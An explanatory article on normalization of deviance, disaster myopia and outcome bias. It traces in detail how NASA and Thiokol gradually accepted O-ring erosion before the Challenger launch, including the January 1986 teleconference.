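# Normalization of Deviance and Disaster Myopia: Why Organizations Discount Warning Incidents

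## Three bodies of research on ignored warnings

Normalization of deviance and disaster myopia are two explanations of why organizations underrate the risk of a disaster until it happens. The first, from the sociology of accidents, describes how people gradually come to accept a fault they once judged unacceptable. The second, from the economics of banking, describes how a rare crisis seems less likely as the last one recedes into the past. Psychologists have since added a third line of research, on how people misread lucky escapes.

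This research tries to explain why many disasters happened even though people had seen, recorded and discussed smaller failures of the same kind. In March 2005 an explosion at a BP-owned oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. Operators had overfilled a column, and petrol escaped from the top of a tower, settled as a vapor cloud and caught fire. The same tower had released vapor six times in the previous ten years, and the plant had called out its firefighters for four of those releases. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) that the site investigated every release but never questioned the design or the way of operating that produced them.

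Other disasters also followed warning incidents. *Flirting with Disaster* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) reports that before the Concorde crash of 2000, burst tires had penetrated the fuel tanks on five earlier flights. Insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs were available, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), and one such strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Catherine Tinsley, a professor of management, says that "many, if not most" man-made disasters were preceded by near misses. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official inquiry reports and concluded that disasters have long incubation periods in which people fail to notice or understand the warning signals. *Organizational disasters*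 (Choo, 2008) takes his conclusion as its starting point.

The warnings may still have been hard to interpret. The retrospective *Barry Turner* reprints an objection by the sociologist Charles Perrow that inquiries examine systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. A refinery with six vapor releases and no explosion never gets a public inquiry. Because of hindsight bias, people who know that an accident happened also tend to believe that anyone watching beforehand should have thought it highly likely.

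### What each literature set out to explain

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching the space shuttle even though the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, kept coming back damaged. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules, and the official report led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", as she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading the archives, and Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the disaster a mistake and not misconduct. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable, and each acceptance became a precedent for the next. Normalization of deviance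 is her term for this process, in which an organization gradually comes to accept conditions it once judged unacceptable. At NASA, managers had followed every launch rule, and the deviance was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. People often use the phrase differently, for workers who habitually skip safety rules.

The economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring asked why a financial system grows more fragile during long periods in which nothing goes badly wrong. They were responding to the heavy lending to foreign borrowers in the 1970s that ended in the debt crisis of 1982. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) defines a shock as a very rare event with very large potential effects, and disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of such shocks. They trace this tendency to two mental shortcuts.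 The availability heuristic is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The threshold heuristic is treating a probability as zero once it seems low enough. Together, these make the perceived chance of a shock fall as time passes without one, until decision makers stop considering it.

Experience does little to correct banks' underestimates of the risk of a shock, because shocks are rare and economies change between them. Someone estimating the risk of floods on a plain can use several centuries of records, provided the land and climate have stayed the same. A banker has no such record, and a bank that completely ignores the possibility of a shock may survive for decades. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that this makes their hypothesis hard to prove, because without knowing the true probability of a shock, nobody can show that a bank underestimated it, even after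 the shock occurs. They compare disaster myopia to a disease that doctors can recognize by its symptoms but cannot yet test for.

Psychologists asked more narrowly why organizations, which do seem to learn from obvious failures, learn so much less from near misses, where only chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers count near misses as successes and therefore feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk a statistician would calculate, because the first can fall while the second stays the same. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reported experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling in which the effect depended on how people interpreted the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took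 more risk the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Most of the near misses that matter in organizations are undramatic. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, focus on the small failures of ordinary business that do no immediate harm and that hardly anyone remarks on.

### Incidents, near misses and outcomes

A warning incident is a failure or anomaly that causes little or no harm but carries information about the risk of a disaster. A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not because of luck. The six vapor releases at Texas City were near misses, since any of them could have exploded if an ignition source had been nearby. Engineers also speak of precursors, which are events in a possible sequence leading to a disaster and help them estimate its probability. The National Academy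 of Engineering committee explains in its note on definitions that a near miss is an almost complete sequence, one event short of an accident.

Discounting means giving a warning incident less weight in decisions than its information deserves. An organization that examines an anomaly, finds good reason to think it harmless and carries on has not discounted it. The proper weight is not obvious, because a warning incident that does not lead to an accident is evidence both that something went wrong and that the system survived it. People can disagree in good faith about which matters more.

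Organizations give warning incidents the wrong weight partly because of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of the risk involved. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from –3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and –0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Part of the increase probably comes from the design,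 because the original students rated both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Baron and Hershey state explicitly that outcomes have some value as evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards learns something about it from each card drawn, and a safe flight likewise provides some evidence about the next one. The bias lies in giving an outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence about the odds.

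### Quiet years and repeated signals

Disaster myopia and normalization of deviance both end with people underrating a risk, but they start from opposite conditions. Disaster myopia, in its original form, develops over long quiet periods. Guttentag and Herring's bankers lower their estimate of the risk because they have gone years without a shock. Normalization of deviance develops while warning signals keep arriving, and competent people see them, record them, analyze them and explain them away.

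The practical difference is in how people respond to a new incident. Guttentag and Herring thought that contrary evidence could correct disaster myopia, so a small failure ought to help, if only as a reminder. In Vaughan's case, repeated incidents had the opposite effect. By mid-1985, O-ring erosion was appearing on every flight, and the engineers took this as assurance that they understood the problem. Collecting more incidents would not have helped much, because the incidents were already on file. The engineers' baseline, the standard of normal performance against which people compare a new anomaly, had shifted.

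Plain ignorance differs from both normalization of deviance and disaster myopia because no warning was received. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines, so the TWA crew had no warning to discount. The airline industry as a whole is more at fault, since United knew of the danger. Before some accidents, there may be no usable warning at all. Perrow argued that trivial faults in complex technologies can combine in ways that no engineer could have predicted.

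In knowing gambling, decision makers understand the risk and take it anyway. A bank that expects the government to rescue it may lend too much even when it estimates the danger accurately, and so may a manager whose bonus will be paid before the crisis. Guttentag and Herring allow for both underestimated risk and knowing gambling, but they use the word "excessive" inconsistently. They first apply it to a bank's exposure when that exposure rests on underestimated probabilities, and a few pages later to risks that people have estimated without bias.

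Real cases do not always fit one category, because the same company can both gamble and make honest errors. BP's Texas City refinery chose not to pay for a flare that would have burned off escaping vapor at the top of the tower, which looks like a gamble. But according to Hopkins, BP's chief executive treated the refinery's low rate of workplace injuries as a measure of its safety against explosions, which looks like an honest error.

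### From signal to lasting action

For a warning incident to change anything, someone has to notice it, recognize it as a warning and pass it on to people who can respond. Those people have to weigh it correctly and act on it, and the organization has to keep the action up. Failure at any one of these steps can be enough to leave the warning without effect. Safety specialists use similar sequences. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) describes one with seven stages, drawing on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

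Disaster myopia keeps people from noticing warnings in the first place. They do not look for signs of an event whose probability they have set at zero, or pay for information that would reveal those signs. Guttentag and Herring treat missing data as a symptom of disaster myopia, because a bank that cannot estimate how much a shock would cost it has probably not thought about the shock.

Normalization of deviance breaks the second link, recognition. The engineers notice the anomaly but treat it as normal. A fixed belief can have the same effect even if the anomaly has never occurred before. In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies had several reports pointing to an attack inside the country, possibly with aircraft, but the general belief was that an attack would come overseas. Choo calls this an epistemic blind spot.

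Warnings can lose force as they are passed on because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the way division of labor, hierarchy and paperwork hide or weaken information without anyone intending it. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about both the O-ring erosion and the foam strikes. But senior administrators depended on the project groups for analysis, and the conclusion they received was that the shuttle was safe to fly.

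Outcome bias and the misreading of near misses distort how managers weigh warnings. They can also keep managers from recognizing a warning at all, since an event already counted as a success does not look like one. Motive also plays a part. In 2000 the drug company Merck had trial results in which the risk of a heart attack or stroke was four times as high with its painkiller Vioxx as with a rival drug, naproxen. Merck answered that naproxen must be protecting the heart, which was a possible explanation of one trial. According to Choo, the company went on to dismiss later studies as flawed, and it withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after more than 80 million patients had taken it.

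Even when an organization weighs a warning correctly, someone still has to pay for the response. Pay schemes, budgets, competition and rules about who may decide what do most of their harm at this fifth link. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings Bank found that the trader Nick Leeson was running both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that kept its records, and they recommended splitting the jobs. Several top executives saw the report, but nobody had split the jobs by February 1995, when Leeson's losses of about $1 billion bankrupted the bank.

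Precautions adopted after a disaster can weaken over the years, much as the fear of a shock does, and new demands on money and staff weaken them further. After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures, recorded every anomaly, brought astronauts into management and vowed to put safety ahead of the schedule. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia 17 years later found that NASA had never made some of the ordered changes to its safety organization, and that other, useful changes had not lasted. Vaughan thinks it is impossible to say how much of this was due to ordinary forgetting. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress had also undermined the changes.

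## How O-ring damage on the space shuttle came to be accepted

The space shuttle took off with a solid-fuel rocket booster on each side. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster's case from four steel segments, which crews stacked. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a metal tongue around the rim of one segment fitted into a groove around the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around the joint and closed the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty filled the space between the rings and the fuel. At ignition, gas from the burning fuel was supposed to press on the putty, compressing the air behind it and forcing the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary did not seal, the secondary was supposed to do so. The joint between the case and the nozzle also had a primary and a secondary ring.

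The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded in *The Cause of the Accident* (1986) that the seals between the two lower segments of Challenger's right booster had failed. In another chapter, *An Accident Rooted in History*, it found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, much less burn them. The original design therefore allowed for no erosion, and any loss of rubber meant that the joint was not working as intended.

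Hot gas could damage a ring in two ways. A jet of gas through a hole in the putty could eat into a ring that had already sealed, which engineers called impingement erosion. Gas could also get past a ring that had not yet sealed, which they called blow-by. Blow-by was more dangerous because the ring lost rubber much faster, and lost it before closing the gap.

### Vaughan's five steps

Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence of five steps that managers and engineers repeated launch after launch:

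1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger, such as a burned O-ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

This sequence was dangerous because, in the third step, engineers compared new damage with the damage NASA had last accepted rather than with the original design. The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and the next review started from there. The standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it, and a reviewer who checked only the latest change would have found it small.

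The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared the engineers' "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so the comparison is not independent support for her account.

### The backup that might not work, 1977–1983

Before the shuttle first flew, a test showed that the joint did not behave as designed. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure of ignition would push the metal parts of the joint together. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor and found that the parts bent away from each other. This effect, called joint rotation, opened the gap at the primary ring by as much as 0.052 inch (1.3 mm). The engineers did not think it would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

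Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the joint. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. In the 1978 memo they warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the 1979 memo they added that the secondary ring could lift completely off the surface it was supposed to seal. The commission found no reply to either memo.

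NASA kept the joint but fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the fit. In 1980 its specialists judged the safety factors adequate. Vaughan points out that Ray had asked for changes and later joined a team that carried out options he had listed. By her account, he came to regard the boosters as an acceptable risk.

The argument for accepting joint rotation was that the secondary O-ring would still seal the joint if the primary failed. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that its complete failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the entry recording this rating, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would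 have rated a joint with that description Criticality 1, without the R.

O-ring erosion first occurred on the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the accident. Vaughan's five steps fit this flight poorly, because NASA seems to have skipped the official ones. According to the commission's appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, the reviewers who cleared the next flight did not discuss the erosion. Marshall also did not give it a tracking number, though it gave one to other anomalies. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began tests.

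In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had rotated. They changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the commission that people in the program had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

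The new rating did not change what managers believed. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the program, told the commission that he had expected a working backup most of the time, except when the small permitted variations in the size of the parts added up badly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, held much the same view. The view had some basis, because the secondary did work in the first moments after ignition, and the Titan, an Air Force rocket with a similar joint, had flown successfully with one ring. But the analysis covered only the geometry of the joint, and nobody had asked how quickly cold rubber would spring back into a widening gap.

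### A limit for something that should not happen, 1984

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, came back with erosion of 0.040 inch in a field joint and 0.039 inch in a nozzle joint. This time the five steps are easy to see. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall tracked the problem and asked for an explanation. Thiokol's engineers replied that a jet of gas had come through a hole in the putty. They argued that such erosion was self-limiting, because the jet would stop once gas had filled the small space in front of the ring.

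Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. At a review on March 8, 1984, the booster managers first called erosion "acceptable." Headquarters agreed at the end of the month, and the next shuttle flew on April 6.

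This argument was better than pointing out that the last flight had survived, because it included a cause, a calculated maximum and a test. It also replaced a requirement of no erosion with a limit of 0.090 inch. The margin between the predicted worst case and the test was about 5%. Mulloy later told the commission that the margin was wide, comparing the deepest erosion found in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. That comparison assumes that the worst erosion so far indicated the worst possible.

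George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, was less comfortable. The day after the March 8 review, he wrote to Mulloy that enough rubber was left to seal the joint, but that if a jet of hot gas burned through the primary O-ring, the secondary O-ring would be exposed to the same kind of jet. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's.

NASA's own leak test also made erosion more common. After stacking a booster, crews checked the rings by pumping air between them. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the test pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, which made more holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, but more than half of the flights after the change did. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because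 they wanted to be sure the rings were in place. The decision was defensible, but it also gave engineers a familiar explanation for each new burn.

Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984, but it treated the request as separate from the decision to launch. Thiokol took more than 15 months to give its final answer, and the shuttle flew nine times in the meantime. One of those flights, 41-D in August 1984, had the first blow-by. In September Mulloy described the O-ring erosion on that flight as "allowable". The next two flights had no O-ring damage. This is an example of what Vaughan calls mixed signals, in which an undamaged flight suggests that engineers have the problem under control.

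### Cold rubber and a burned secondary ring, 1985

On January 24, 1985, flight 51-C took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any launch so far. The deepest erosion was 0.038 inch, less than on STS-2. But hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints. In one of them, it had blackened the grease around almost a third of the ring and heated the secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, thought this was far more serious than earlier damage. However, NASA's accepted limit was for the depth of erosion, which was unremarkable on this flight.

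Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. They concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". They described the weather before the launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Vaughan calls the warning a weak signal, because people did not expect such weather to recur.

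Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In August Thiokol's Brian Russell told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition and had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

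The flight records also showed that damage was more common when the joints were colder. Of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, three had heat damage in the field joints. All four flights at 63°F or colder had such damage, although the last of these did not fly until January 1986. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the accident.

A different flight, 51-B, caused more alarm at the time. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints in June 1985, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch but had held. Mulloy explained to the commission that the calculated maximum assumed that the primary ring would seal. When it did not, gas kept flowing past it to fill the space behind, and the erosion continued.

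In July Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems that NASA had to deal with before flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that crews had checked the failed nozzle joint at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had probably hidden a ring that could never have sealed. A check at 200 pounds would catch such a ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the failure had not made him doubt the analysis of the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger check. His answer explained why this failure should not recur, but it did not show that the erosion calculation was sound. The constraint did not cover field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger.

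On August 19, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and urged faster work on a repair. They also concluded it was safe to keep flying, provided every joint passed the leak check and met the requirements for cleanliness and fit.

The table shows the main flights in this history. Depths are for primary rings, in inches. All figures and quotations come from the commission.

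| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Deepest erosion, field joints | Deepest erosion, nozzle joints | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov. 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 | None | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B | Feb. 1984 | 57°F | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D | Aug. 1984 | 70°F | 0.028 | 0.046, with blow-by | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | Jan. 1985 | 53°F | 0.038, with blow-by | None, but blow-by | "Acceptable risk" |
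| 51-B | Apr. 1985 | 75°F | None | 0.171, with blow-by | "Closed" after a change to the leak check |
| 51-I | Aug. 1985 | 76°F | None | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct. 1985 | 75°F | None, but blow-by | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | Nov. 1985 | 76°F | None | 0.039, with blow-by elsewhere | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

Flight 61-A shows most clearly how the baseline for acceptable erosion moved. Its nozzle erosion of 0.075 inch was deeper than on any earlier flight except 51-B, and slightly more than the 0.070 inch maximum in Thiokol's revised calculation. Managers could describe it as within experience only because 51-B had been so much worse. 51-B had led Mulloy to impose a launch constraint in July, but by November it was part of the standard for judging other flights. A month later, erosion no longer counted as an anomaly. Headquarters heard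 that 61-B had no anomalies, although both of its nozzle joints had eroded rings.

### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the idea of a safety margin in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. On 51-C, he wrote, the erosion had gone about a third of the way to the center of the ring's cross-section. Officials called this a safety factor of three because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the center.

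Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected weight or flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". Until engineers understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, they could not rule out erosion three times as deep.

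Engineers had an explanation for the erosion and had calculated its maximum depth, but the calculation was too uncertain to support the 5% margin that NASA accepted in March 1984. Feynman examined the calculation, which assumed that erosion increased with heat raised to the power 0.58. Engineers had obtained that number by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the value on the line and others were half, so a real burn could easily be twice as deep as predicted. The strength of the gas jet also depended on holes in the putty, which nobody could predict.

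Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. Engineers eventually set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which they had seen the earliest cracks. They counted only a complete fracture as a failure, so they could still claim that no blade had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that NASA knew this.

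Feynman compared continuing to fly with erosion to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board object that people who play Russian roulette know they may die, whereas NASA's engineers had analyzed the damage and believed the shuttle was safe. Their point about the engineers' beliefs is fair, but Feynman was arguing about how much a safe flight proves, and he himself wrote that officials had "fooled themselves". He and Vaughan agree more than the dispute suggests, since her account explains why competent people did not notice the bad reasoning he identified.

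### Whether people followed the rules

Vaughan examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and concluded that NASA's rules had allowed all three. For example, she found that a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review. The commissioners had thought that "waiving" a constraint meant ignoring it. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in the papers for other shuttle parts, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the analyses that supported earlier flights. Following the procedures also reassured people that they had done everything possible.

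The commission's evidence only partly supports the claim. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle program, but Marshall did not report this one. The commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing papers for the flight readiness reviews. A 1980 Marshall letter also required more than an extra review. A problem remained a constraint until someone resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could argue that the stronger leak check met this test for a ring that never sealed, but nobody could have argued that the test was met for erosion in general.

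These lapses mostly concern reporting and tracking. The decisions to accept erosion went through the proper reviews, usually with the engineers' agreement, so Vaughan has a strong case that those decisions were a mistake. What the managers who approved the flights told investigators suggests that they did not privately believe the joint was likely to fail. Her case would be much weaker if they had. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because the expensive boosters sank without them, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings".

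Some engineers were much more worried by the second half of 1985. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a failure like the one on 51-B could also happen in a field joint, and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that this would not have alarmed NASA readers, because "catastrophe" was a routine category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Some people may have read it that way, but Boisjoly clearly meant it as an unusual warning. In the text reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he opens by saying he is writing to make sure management is fully aware of the problem. He also called the decision to keep flying "mistakenly accepted" and wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

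In August, Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals. By October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, was complaining that others in the company were delaying the team's work. He told colleagues on the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he later admitted to the commission that he had not told "the right people".

In December, with the joint still unrepaired, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, which would end its review before every flight. Russell told the commission that he drafted the request "because I was asked to do it". He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy said that he had rejected the request and that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Because of that error, he said, the constraint did not come up in the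 readiness review for Challenger.

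## How warnings weaken on their way to decision makers

The mistaken closure was one of several reasons the people who decided whether Challenger would fly knew so little about the O-rings. NASA reviewed every flight at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their hardware to project managers at Marshall or another NASA center. The project managers answered to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, was above him and chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

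Information is lost as it moves up an organization, even if everyone is honest. An engineer can spend months on one seal, but a manager two levels up has to consider the whole shuttle, so the people in between summarize. They tend to cut whatever they believe they have resolved, and the manager cannot tell from the summary what they cut. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists it alongside normalization of deviance and what she calls the culture of production, in which compromises between cost, schedule and safety were routine.

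### What headquarters heard about the cold

Reports of the damage on flight 51-C, in January 1985, lost detail at almost every stage. Boisjoly inspected the boosters himself and believed that cold had kept the primary rings from sealing in time. Mulloy, who ran the booster project, requested a full history of the problem in an urgent message. On February 8 Thiokol presented 26 charts on the damage to his project, naming cold as a factor. Four days later he and Thiokol took a slightly shorter version to the shuttle office above his, with a summary that listed the item as "closed." Marshall's director and his board heard no detailed account on February 14. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Mulloy showed headquarters two charts on February 21. These listed the damage as acceptable because of "limited exposure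 and redundancy" and no longer mentioned temperature.

The charts sent to headquarters also contained a false assurance of "redundancy," which meant a working secondary ring. NASA had officially stopped assuming the secondary ring would work two years earlier. A manager who saw only these charts had no reason to ask about cold and could wrongly believe that the backup made the design safe.

In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly describes a more deliberate weakening of warnings. He writes that NASA's managers insisted on softening his view of the cold for the higher boards. Thiokol's engineering managers then held back the March 1985 tests of cold rubber until July because they thought the results too sensitive to release. In October, before he spoke to about 130 technical experts at a conference, Marshall sent instructions not to say how urgent the repair was. Vaughan's concept covers unintended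 losses, so it does not explain these deliberate ones. Boisjoly was writing after the accident and had a stake in how it was explained, but his account is consistent with the commission's record of the shrinking charts. The chart he remembers as the final one still mentioned low temperature, so he may not have known what headquarters saw.

Aldrich also missed warnings because of how NASA handled its paperwork. His office reviewed every anomaly that the projects logged, but Marshall did not count erosion as an anomaly and so did not log it. When Marshall ordered new casings to test changes to the joint, it dealt directly with headquarters about the funding, and Aldrich never saw the request. At the final review for Challenger, on January 15, 1986, Mulloy reported no anomalies on flight 61-C, which had taken off three days earlier. Marshall had held its own reviews before anyone could inspect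 that flight's boosters, which turned out to have eroded rings in a nozzle joint and a field joint.

Lost information does not fully explain why organizations discount warnings, though. The Rogers Commission judged the August 1985 briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but headquarters let the flights continue.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On January 27 NASA postponed Challenger's launch to 9:38 the next morning because of high winds. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (–6°C) overnight and reach only 26°F by launch. NASA helped raise the question of the cold when Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether it worried the company. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah, and they agreed that the forecast was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior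 representative at Kennedy Space Center, told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and he advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. But Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he did not call Aldrich.

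The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to move into the gap. If the primary ring took too long, the joint would already have rotated, and the secondary ring might not seal either. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness." Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on flight 51-C. Mulloy asked for the view of Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

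The managers at Marshall and Kennedy objected. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Mulloy said NASA had been flying since 1982 on the understanding that only one of the two rings might work, and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed this. NASA had a launch limit of 31°F for the air but none for the joints, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He may have asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch, a remark he later said people had taken out of context. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

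These objections had some merit. The 53°F figure came from the coldest flight so far, and nobody had shown that it was a physical limit. Mulloy also cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. In reply to Sally Ride, he conceded to the commission that neither test had used an actual joint.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, agreed that the primary ring could tolerate losing three times as much rubber as in the worst case so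 far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later explained his reversal to the Rogers Commission. Before earlier flights, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not. The data were too limited to prove either case, so the launch depended on which side had to prove its case. Feynman remarked at the hearing that Thiokol could not have proved the seals would fail, since five of the seals did not fail.

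Some participants dispute that the burden shifted. Brian Russell of Thiokol said the call had felt much like an ordinary readiness review. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to think again and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. McDonald, however, testified that NASA had not considered the 53°F recommendation acceptable and had asked for a reassessment. Both accounts can be true, because a contractor may take a customer's rejection of its advice as a request to reconsider, even if the customer never gives an order.

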